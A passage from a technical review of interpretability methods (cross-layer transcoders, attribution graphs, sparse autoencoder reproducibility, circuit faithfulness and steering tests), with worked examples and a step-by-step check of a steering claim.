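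Training a separate tool for each layer can also create false connections. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) points out that one SAE may represent a feature with a single latent while the next layer's SAE splits it among several. The paper proposes SAEs that share latents across layers, and tests them by measuring how few connections are needed to preserve the model's predictions. In a toy transformer, sharing latents improved this measure by about 60% when it was taken relative to the number of possible connections. Without that adjustment, the shared design did better at one MLP block and worse at the other three.

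Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction gives the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, for an 18-layer language model. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The rate is this low partly because they excluded easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident, and partly because reconstruction errors compound from layer to layer.

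They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. At each layer and token, they also add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction, so the local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. This isn't evidence that the CLT is right, because the correction would produce the same match even if every latent were inactive.

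### Attribution graphs and pruning

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the errors and the output logits. For two latents at the same token, the direct effect of latent i on a later latent j is

zᵢ Σ dᵢ(ℓ) · wⱼ

where the sum runs from latent i's layer to the one before latent j's. Frozen attention heads can carry further effects, including effects between tokens. The edges into a latent add up to its score before the activation threshold.

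Sparsity determines which latents become nodes in the graph. The graph leaves out a latent whose score falls just below its threshold. It also leaves out latents that other latents have suppressed, which can hide the main mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" latents. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to know to look for the suppressed group.

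Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal latents.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets half its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score counts only the influence that traces back to the tokens, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score averages the non-error share of each node's inputs, weighted by the node's influence on the output, which gives (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. On one example prompt, the CLT and per-layer transcoders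 had almost the same completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

Completeness can therefore stay high even when a tool no longer fits the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested a CLT after editing a single fact in the language model's weights. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06.

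Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node over paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep those that account for 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of what remains. The node threshold makes a large difference, as these results for one prompt show:

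| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Here the removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand to keep graphs readable. Because the ranking uses absolute values, it also treats two large effects as influential when they cancel each other out. Researchers usually simplify further by grouping similar latents and showing only the groups that interest them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the circuits interpreted in an earlier study using SAEs had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's performance.

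### Perturbing the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its paths are hypotheses about the original model. To test one, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of latents and inject the resulting change into the original model's MLP outputs. They often multiply the activations by −1 because setting them to zero has too little effect. When they did this to the latents for a final digit of 6 in "36+59", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the latents for a final digit of 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest.

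A CLT latent writes to many layers. If a researcher adds its contribution at each one, the change at one layer may also alter the next layer's output, so part of the effect is applied twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, in which they calculate the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let only the layers after that range respond.

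In some of these tests, suppressing the first latent will almost always change the second one as the graph predicts, because with attention frozen, an edge depends only on the first latent's activation and fixed weights. These tests are informative when they also measure whether the change affects later latents and the output.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested a path in this way in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In their graphs for "Someone who handles financial records is", latents for "accountant" activated latents that promote "an". Multiplying the "accountant" latents by five made Qwen3 models much more likely to output "an", while multiplying random latents did not. The effect was much smaller when they repeated the edit with all other latents frozen, so the "accountant" latents must have worked largely through other latents, as the graph suggested.

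Broader tests of CLT graphs gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it in the original model. When they perturbed the original and local replacement models in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. In their case studies, they usually perturbed whole groups of latents and reported the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes a successful test more likely.

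### A two-step computation that becomes one step

A CLT can also reconstruct every layer perfectly and still give the wrong circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, demonstrates this with a hand-built model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1, and the first layer computes

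e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1. Otherwise both are 0. The numbers g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 inputs. The second layer's transcoder learned the real computation, reading only e, f, g and h. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT never activated a second-layer latent but still reconstructed i perfectly, using eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four of these each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer.

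For example, a latent with the activation ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is active only when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. It can write 1 to e and g in the first layer and 1 to i in the second. On that input, the model and such a CLT respond to edits as follows:

| Edit | i in the model | i in the CLT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate the latent | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only e between the layers | 0 | 1 |

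Ablating the latent lowers i in the model because the second layer no longer receives e and g. In the CLT, the latent writes i directly, so ablating it also lowers i, and the result appears to confirm the CLT's circuit. Subtracting the latent's contribution to i as well, while letting the second layer respond, would count the effect twice and give −1. Only removing e by itself reveals the missing step. The researchers recommend this kind of test, which breaks the connection between two layers, to distinguish a multi-step computation from a single feature that several layers strengthen.

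The CLT's mistake resembles the memorizing latent in Olah's absolute-value model, but here the shortcut skips an entire layer.

### Why the penalty favors shortcuts

The incentive comes from how the penalty measures a latent's decoder directions. Suppose a latent has activation 1 and writes to nine layers, with a decoder direction of length 1 for each. The joint norm treats these directions as one vector, which has length √9 = 3. Adding their lengths instead gives 9, the same as for nine latents that each write to one layer. Before the tanh, the joint norm therefore penalizes one latent that writes to nine layers only a third as much as nine single-layer latents combined. A shortcut from an early layer can use a latent that is already active, while representing the real intermediate steps requires additional latents.

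The researchers suggested penalizing the sum of the separate norms instead, but had not trained a CLT this way. A commenter who tried it on CLTs for Qwen3 reported that how L0 varied between layers changed little, and that the decoder norms became more varied, which made the constant c harder to set.

The tanh may be part of the reason. With c = 1, the single latent's penalty is tanh(3), or 0.995, before multiplying by λ. Nine separate latents have a total penalty of 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9. Using separate norms inside the tanh raises the single latent's penalty only to tanh(9), which is almost exactly 1. The single latent's penalty remains far lower because the tanh is already nearly flat at 3.

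Removing the penalty doesn't remove the incentive to add decoder directions either. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents per token across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. A latent's score is its activation times its joint decoder norm, so additional decoder directions incur no penalty and make the latent more likely to be selected.

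### Signs of shortcuts in language models

The ICML study also looked for shortcuts in language models. The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on the same GPT-2-small data, with about 12 to 15 active latents per layer on average. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, even though the researchers trained all the layers jointly, so the activations alone don't explain the CLT's imbalance.

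In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, Zhuo and colleagues found that L0 peaked in the middle, at layer 16, for both their own CLT and a JumpReLU CLT, whose L0 ranged from 1.35 to 28.49 across layers. Most of the variation in their own CLT's L0 reflected real differences in how hard the layers were to reconstruct. Between layers 5 and 27, L0 correlated at 0.85 with the reconstruction error of a CLT limited to 10 latents in every layer. But layer 3 had an L0 of 13.8 despite being easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had an L0 of only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early latents' ability to write to every later layer. An uneven L0 is therefore a reason to check for shortcuts but doesn't prove they exist.

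The ICML study's other comparison used Gemma-2-2B. For each of several dozen prompts, the researchers summed the positive edges in the attribution graph by layer. The cumulative total grew steadily through the model with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 with a CLT. Some concentration is expected even from an accurate CLT, since one early latent can correctly represent a feature that many layers strengthen. The two tools also came from different groups, so their training may have differed in other ways.

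The per-layer and CLT graphs disagreed most clearly on the MIT software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with almost 100% probability. The per-layer graph contained two important groups of late latents. One promoted forms of "sell", and the other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more verbs of that kind. According to this graph, the model combines general knowledge of grammar with a small amount of memorization. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb group. Its "sell" latents connected mostly to latents in layers 0 and 1 that identified individual tokens or were active almost everywhere, which suggests that the model simply looks up a memorized text.

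The verb latents were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and in none of 20 controls. Steering with a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. A general grammatical direction therefore seems to affect the output even in the memorized text.

But this doesn't settle which graph is right. As the researchers acknowledge, Gemma may complete the license by looking it up, in which case the intermediate steps are artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. Steering with a transcoder latent can't show how the model computes that latent's direction. A better test would block the verb latents' supposed inputs from reaching the layer where those latents appear, and check whether the prediction changes.

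Ameisen and colleagues recognize the same risk in their Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other over several layers, but the CLT graph does not show this. The CLT graph is shorter and easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the model works the way the per-layer graph shows.

### Fidelity at different sparsity levels

Researchers often justify a circuit by showing that the replacement model makes the same predictions as the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (May 2026) reports such a check for per-layer transcoders on four Qwen3 models. It compares them on prompts for storing, updating and using an AI agent's memories:

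| Model | Transcoders | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Low L0 | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4B | Standard L0 | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8B | Standard L0 | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14B | Low L0 | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

The sparser transcoders did slightly better, but with 150 prompts per model, the difference in top-token agreement amounts to two prompts. No model had both kinds of transcoder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of the model. The prompts were also unusually narrow. Each ended partway through a structured answer, and in one task the next token began one of four commands. This probably helps explain why agreement was so much higher than the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues found on varied text.

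The paper uses the 98.7% figure to argue that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model. That conclusion is too strong, because the Boolean CLT had perfect outputs but was still missing a step. Using a fixed cutoff of 10 latents also exaggerates the contrast between the 8B and 4B models. When the researchers ablated the top 10 latents for storing facts in the 8B model, the probability of the model's answer fell by 0.22 more than with random latents. With the top 100, the difference was 0.36. In the 4B model, the difference hardly changed, going from 0.70 to 0.72.

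A tool that preserves predictions better can also produce graphs with lower scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that corrected MLP neurons preserved predictions better than transcoders, but graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than those built from Gemma Scope's transcoders. When Zhuo and colleagues let the number of latents vary by layer, however, both reconstruction and graph scores improved.

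### Whether circuits reproduce the model's errors

Another way to evaluate a circuit is to leave it intact in the original model and replace all other activations. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) tested how the choice of replacement affects the result. Its circuits consist of attention heads or connections between model components, but the same questions apply to circuits made of transcoder latents.

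They first calculated a standard faithfulness score:

F = (m_circuit − m_empty)/(m_model − m_empty)

Here m is the correct answer's average lead over the strongest alternative, and m_empty is that lead when the circuit is empty. A score of 1 means the circuit has the same average lead as the model.

In the main task, GPT-2-small had to choose between two names, such as Mary and John. The table gives F for four circuits and, in parentheses, the percentage of the model's errors that each circuit reproduced. The replacement activations were averages over other prompts, values from a similar prompt with three different names, or constants trained to keep the output close to the model's.

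| Circuit | Averages | Another prompt | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads chosen by hand | 0.96 (15%) | 0.64 (41%) | 0.91 (10%) |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 (12%) | 0.89 (25%) | 0.87 (8%) |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 (42%) | 0.91 (51%) | 0.99 (44%) |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.49 (11%) | 1.00 (18%) | 0.97 (15%) |

The hand-chosen circuit looks almost complete when activations outside it are replaced with averages, but much less complete when they are replaced with activations from another prompt. Using another prompt's activations also made the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors, partly because the circuit became less reliable. Its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 99.5% to 91.2%. Since there are only two names to choose from, any wrong answer the circuit gives on a prompt the model also gets wrong counts as a match.

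Average scores hide errors because only about 0.9% of prompts produce them. Suppose the model favors the correct name by 3 logits on 99 prompts and the wrong name by 1 logit on one. The correct name's average lead is 2.96 logits, compared with 3 for a circuit that favors it by 3 logits on every prompt. If m_empty is 0, F is 1.01, so the circuit appears to be an excellent match even though it doesn't reproduce the model's error.

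The three automated methods were designed to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, so rewarding only correct answers can't be the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in one method, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9% to 37%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Some errors may be hard for a circuit to reproduce because the model's answer had only a small lead over the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally small leads. On science questions, some of the gaps between errors and correct answers disappeared. One Llama circuit agreed with the model on 80% of all correct answers but only 47% of the matched ones, compared with 55% of errors. On the names task, every circuit still reproduced errors less often than correct answers.

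Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention-head outputs, each at a particular position in the sentence, back to the hand-chosen circuit. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

Restoring the heads also revealed that the object, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", affected which person the model named. The original circuit had left out this influence. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing the information these heads read from the object with that of "snack" made the circuit choose the correct name.

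## Repeating the intervention with another tool

Per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder produced different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT license, and comparing their graphs could not show which was right. Repeating an intervention with a second tool has the same problem. The results may agree because both tools share a bias, and a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is misleading.

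| What changes | What agreement leaves open | What could cause disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Effects of the penalty, L0 and training data | An arbitrary choice between equally good dictionaries, or a bad match between latents |
| Sparsity level | Both L0 values may be too low | Mixed features, or latents that miss some inputs |
| SAE variant | Both variants may favor the same high-variance directions | Shrinkage, thresholds, absorption |
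| Type of tool | Both may rely on the same biased examples | The tools may cover different parts of the computation |

Varying the seed is a useful first test because every newly trained tool has one. If two SAEs that differ only in their seed give different results for a latent, the same difference between SAEs with different L0 values is only weak evidence that L0 caused it.

A researcher can repeat an intervention with a new SAE by looking for the original latent's counterpart and editing that, or by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of latents, and checking whether the conclusion is the same. The conclusion can hold even when the original latent has no counterpart in the new SAE.

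### How often latents recur across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, while two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

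Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret, so a clear label is weak evidence that a latent will recur. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its partner in another SAE was only about 0.10.

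In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. Removing random sets of unstable latents from the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions much less than removing sets of stable ones, even though the unstable sets were four times as large.

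That result is an average over random sets, so a latent with a large effect may still be unstable. Few of the most important latents in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs recurred with another seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents span similar subspaces in different SAEs, though their individual directions differ. Suppose two SAEs each use three latents to cover the same plane. The first has directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the second at 60, 180 and 300. The first SAE reconstructs an activation of length 1 at 0 degrees with one latent. The second reconstructs it equally well with two, at 60 and 300 degrees, each with activation 1. Ablating the first SAE's latent removes the activation, but ablating one of the second SAE's two latents leaves a vector of length 1 along the other. Removing everything in the plane would have the same effect whichever SAE the researcher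 used, but it tests a broader claim than ablating a single latent does.

### The cross-seed output test

Li's comparison of matched ablations (November 2026) used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs with an L1 penalty, sampled 128 latents from each and matched them to latents in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs. For each pair, Li measured how far the effects of the two ablations on the encoder's final output differed:

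ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from ablating the original latent, δ′ is the change from ablating its match, and the sums cover 500 images that Li had not used for training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the effects is at most half the size of the original effect. For example, a match whose effect has the same direction as the original but half the size just passes.

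| Setting | L0 | Pairs that pass | Close matches that fail | Latents that pass with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 552 | 12% | 208 of 512 | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 223 | 41% | 281 of 1,338 | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 76 | 70% | 226 of 2,016 | 368 of 640 |

A close match has a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder directions. Only close matches passed, but about two in five of them failed at DINOv2 layer 6. The settings differ in too many ways to show why the pass rates vary so much. Doubling the tolerance to 0.5 raised the lowest rate only to 16% and the highest to 75%, so the tolerance is not the main reason.

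Pairs rarely passed by accident in three controls. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. None of 4,608 passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches. One of 5,120 passed when the SAEs were trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations.

A further check shows that decoder directions can be misleading. Li copied each SAE, kept every decoder direction and reassigned the encoder vectors to different latents. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 passed.

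Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's contributions. In any setting, this worked for at most 11 of the pairs that were not close matches. The subspace result from GPT-2 therefore doesn't imply that a group of latents can replace a missing one. Two groups can span the same space but be active on different tokens.

### How scale changes the verdict

The output test has to run the encoder's later layers for every ablation. At DINOv2 layer 6, this took about 1.08 seconds per pair, compared with 0.01 seconds to compare contributions at the edited layer. Li calls the cheaper measure the layer error:

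1 + r² − 2rcρ

As before, r is the relative strength of the match, c compares the decoder directions and ρ compares the activations across tokens.

Suppose c = 0.97 and ρ = 0.9, so that the latents point in nearly the same direction and are active on much the same tokens. The verdict at a tolerance of 0.25 then depends on r:

| r | Layer error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.380 | Fails |
| 1 | 0.254 | Fails |
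| 0.8 | 0.243 | Passes |
| 0.6 | 0.312 | Fails |

A difference in scale alone can therefore change the verdict. The match with r = 0.8 passes, even though one with the same overall strength as the original narrowly fails. The error is lowest at r = cρ, or about 0.87, because subtracting slightly less helps when part of what is subtracted is wrong. Swapping which latent counts as the original can also change the verdict, since an r of 0.8 becomes 1.25 and the same pair fails.

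Researchers could separate differences in scale from other differences by also reporting the error that remains after rescaling the match to fit as well as possible. This error is 1 − (cρ)², or 0.24 here, whichever latent comes first. If a pair fails before rescaling and passes afterward, the two latents differ mainly in strength, and the refit test can show whether a penalty has shrunk one of them.

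The formula also explains why steering can work with another tool when ablation doesn't. Steering by addition makes the same edit to every token, so ρ is 1, and the researcher sets r. With c = 0.97 and equal strengths, the error is only 0.06.

The layer error predicted the result of the output test well, with 23 to 34 mistakes among the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule that used only the cosines of the encoder vectors and decoder directions made 57 to 86 mistakes. But one pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on a new set of images, so the later layers can turn a small difference into a large one. The layer error is suitable for screening pairs, but the output test should be used for any edit whose final effect matters.

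### Agreement from a shared bias

If reproducibility were the goal, L1 SAEs would be the obvious choice. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE variants on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents:

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
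| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

Paulo and Belrose likewise found that L1 SAEs were more reproducible than TopK SAEs. But if the penalty has shrunk a latent's activations equally in two L1 SAEs, they can agree perfectly, with c, ρ and r all equal to 1 and a layer error of 0, even though each ablation leaves part of the feature in the model. Refitting the activations or repeating the ablation with a TopK SAE could reveal this error, but changing the seed can't.

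The TopK rows suggest a similar problem with sparsity. Latents were more stable at k = 32 than at k = 80, so choosing L0 by stability across seeds would favor sparser SAEs, which are also the most likely to mix features that occur together. Two SAEs with L0 values of 20 and 40 could learn the same mixed direction because both values are too low. A more useful comparison includes an L0 well above the original, with at least two seeds at each level.

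Public SAEs may not provide an independent test. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same random seed, and decoder directions can stay close to where they started. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10% of training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions had moved little, yet the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Two Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width could therefore agree partly because of their shared starting point.

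### Whether any dictionary is the right one

Checking an SAE against a better one would be easy if there were a correct dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether any dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of latents that cannot be split further.

To test completeness, the researchers moved latents from larger GPT-2 SAEs into smaller ones. If a latent's cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Closer latents usually made the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. A latent may therefore lack a counterpart in a smaller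 SAE only because that SAE had no room for it.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, since their latents can be combinations of simpler ones. The researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, and it approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The direction for "Einstein" split into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These sums explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a latent may also contain something specific that the simpler directions leave out.

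What an ablation removes can depend on the size of the SAE. Suppose a small SAE has separate latents for colors and shapes, while a large one has a latent for each combination, such as "blue square". Ablating "blue" in the small SAE removes the color and keeps the shape. The large SAE has no equivalent edit, because ablating "blue square" affects only blue squares, and ablating every blue latent also removes the shapes of blue objects. Both SAEs could reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the different results wouldn't show that either was faulty. Directional ablation along blue would give a comparison that doesn't depend on how either SAE divides the objects into latents.

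### Comparing with a random dictionary

A result can also survive every change of SAE because the test is too easy. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by restricting what an SAE could learn. In some SAEs they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in others they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. They then tested selective edits to facts, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris but not the language. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

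| Decoder directions | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 |
| Cosine with random start at least 0.8 | 79% | 0.73 |
| Cosine with random start at least 0.95 | 69% | 0.68 |
| Fixed at random values | 43–57% | 0.55–0.56 |

The paper concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs, but those baselines differ a lot in how random they are. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a feature of the model. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so such a direction can have learned a lot. The fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did clearly worse on this layer. At layer 19, however, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the fixed directions 0.49, so the test barely separated them.

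The edits also use a trained mask that selects which latents to change. With about 74,000 latents, training the mask can find a useful combination even if no single latent means much, so a good editing score is weak evidence about individual latents. Reproducing one particular ablation is a much stricter test, which may be why no pair passed with random decoders in Li's experiments.

As a control for their own interventions, researchers can train an SAE with a fixed random decoder and repeat the whole search for latents. If the best edit from this SAE works as well as the one from the original SAE, the original edit's success isn't evidence that the original SAE learned anything relevant. The original edit may still have a real effect on the model.

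### When the conclusion survives but the latents don't

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues studied how training on math problems changes a small Qwen model. The training rewarded correct answers only if they appeared in a required format. Du and colleagues trained one TopK SAE on activations from before, during and after this training, so that each latent kept the same meaning. The latents that became more active mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and LaTeX delimiters, while those that became less active responded more to the content of the problems.

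Repeating the analysis with BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs gave the same broad pattern each time, but the individual latents matched poorly across SAEs. Among the three sparse variants (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), the directions that training strengthened most had a typical best-match cosine of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs agreed much better with each other, at 0.81, but each had more than 5,000 active latents per token, compared with 32 for TopK, so they may agree because neither became sparse. Matches between these two and the sparse variants were close to random.

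The agreement among the five SAEs supports the claim that training strengthened formatting, but not a claim about any particular latent. This evidence is also limited because all five SAEs used the same activations. A measurement that uses no SAE provides stronger support. After brief training, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%, while accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

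The steering results support the same conclusion. Adding the strengthened directions to the original model at α = 10 raised the share of correctly formatted answers to 60%. At α = 20 it fell to 3%, and almost no answers were correct. Du and colleagues ran this experiment with the TopK SAE, so the comparison of five variants doesn't show that steering with the others would work.

A different type of tool gives a more independent check, although it may answer a slightly different question. A transcoder covers only the MLP, so if an attention head writes a feature into the residual stream, an SAE could find it there while the transcoder finds nothing, and both results would be correct. A difference of means avoids the SAE's sparsity penalty, but if the researcher uses the same labeled examples to compute it and to choose the SAE latent, both directions can pick up the same irrelevant difference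 between the examples.

### A steering claim checked in order of cost

Suppose a researcher claims that latent 812 in a TopK SAE with k = 40 represents formality. Adding its direction at strength 30 raises the average formality of a chat model's replies by 3.0 points on a ten-point scale. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. Inspect the weights. The decoder direction has length 1, so the edit has length 30, about a quarter of the length of a typical activation. The direction barely overlaps with the one that carries massive activations. Verdict: the size of the edit is clear, and the claim can go forward.
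2. Run the encoder on 200 formal and 200 casual passages. The fired fraction is 90% on the formal ones and 30% on the casual ones, and most of the casual passages that activate the latent are about law. Verdict: the latent detects formality, but it may also represent legal topics.
3. Refit the active latents. The average activation changes by less than 1%. Verdict: there is no sign of shrinkage, so the strength of 30 is not large merely because the SAE underestimates activations.
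4. Steer with 20 other latents from the same SAE, matching their doses on a separate set of neutral prompts. They raise formality by 0.4 points on average and by at most 0.9. Verdict: the effect is specific to this direction, and not what any edit of similar impact would do.
5. Steer along the difference of means between formal and casual versions of the same texts, which keeps the topic constant. At strength 30, formality rises by 2.7 points. Unwanted legal terms appear in 3% of replies, compared with 18% for latent 812. Verdict: the model can be made more formal without this SAE, and the legal terms are a side effect of the latent.
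6. Repeat the search for a formality latent in an existing SAE with k = 160. The best latent has a cosine of 0.9 with latent 812. It raises formality by 3.3 points, and legal terms appear in 5% of replies. Verdict: the low k may have mixed law into latent 812, but the two SAEs also have different seeds.
7. Train two new SAEs at each value of k and repeat the search in all four. Legal terms appear in 15% and 19% of replies at k = 40, and in 4% and 6% at k = 160. Verdict: the side effect follows k rather than the seed. The claim that adding this direction makes replies more formal survives, but the claim that latent 812 represents formality alone does not.
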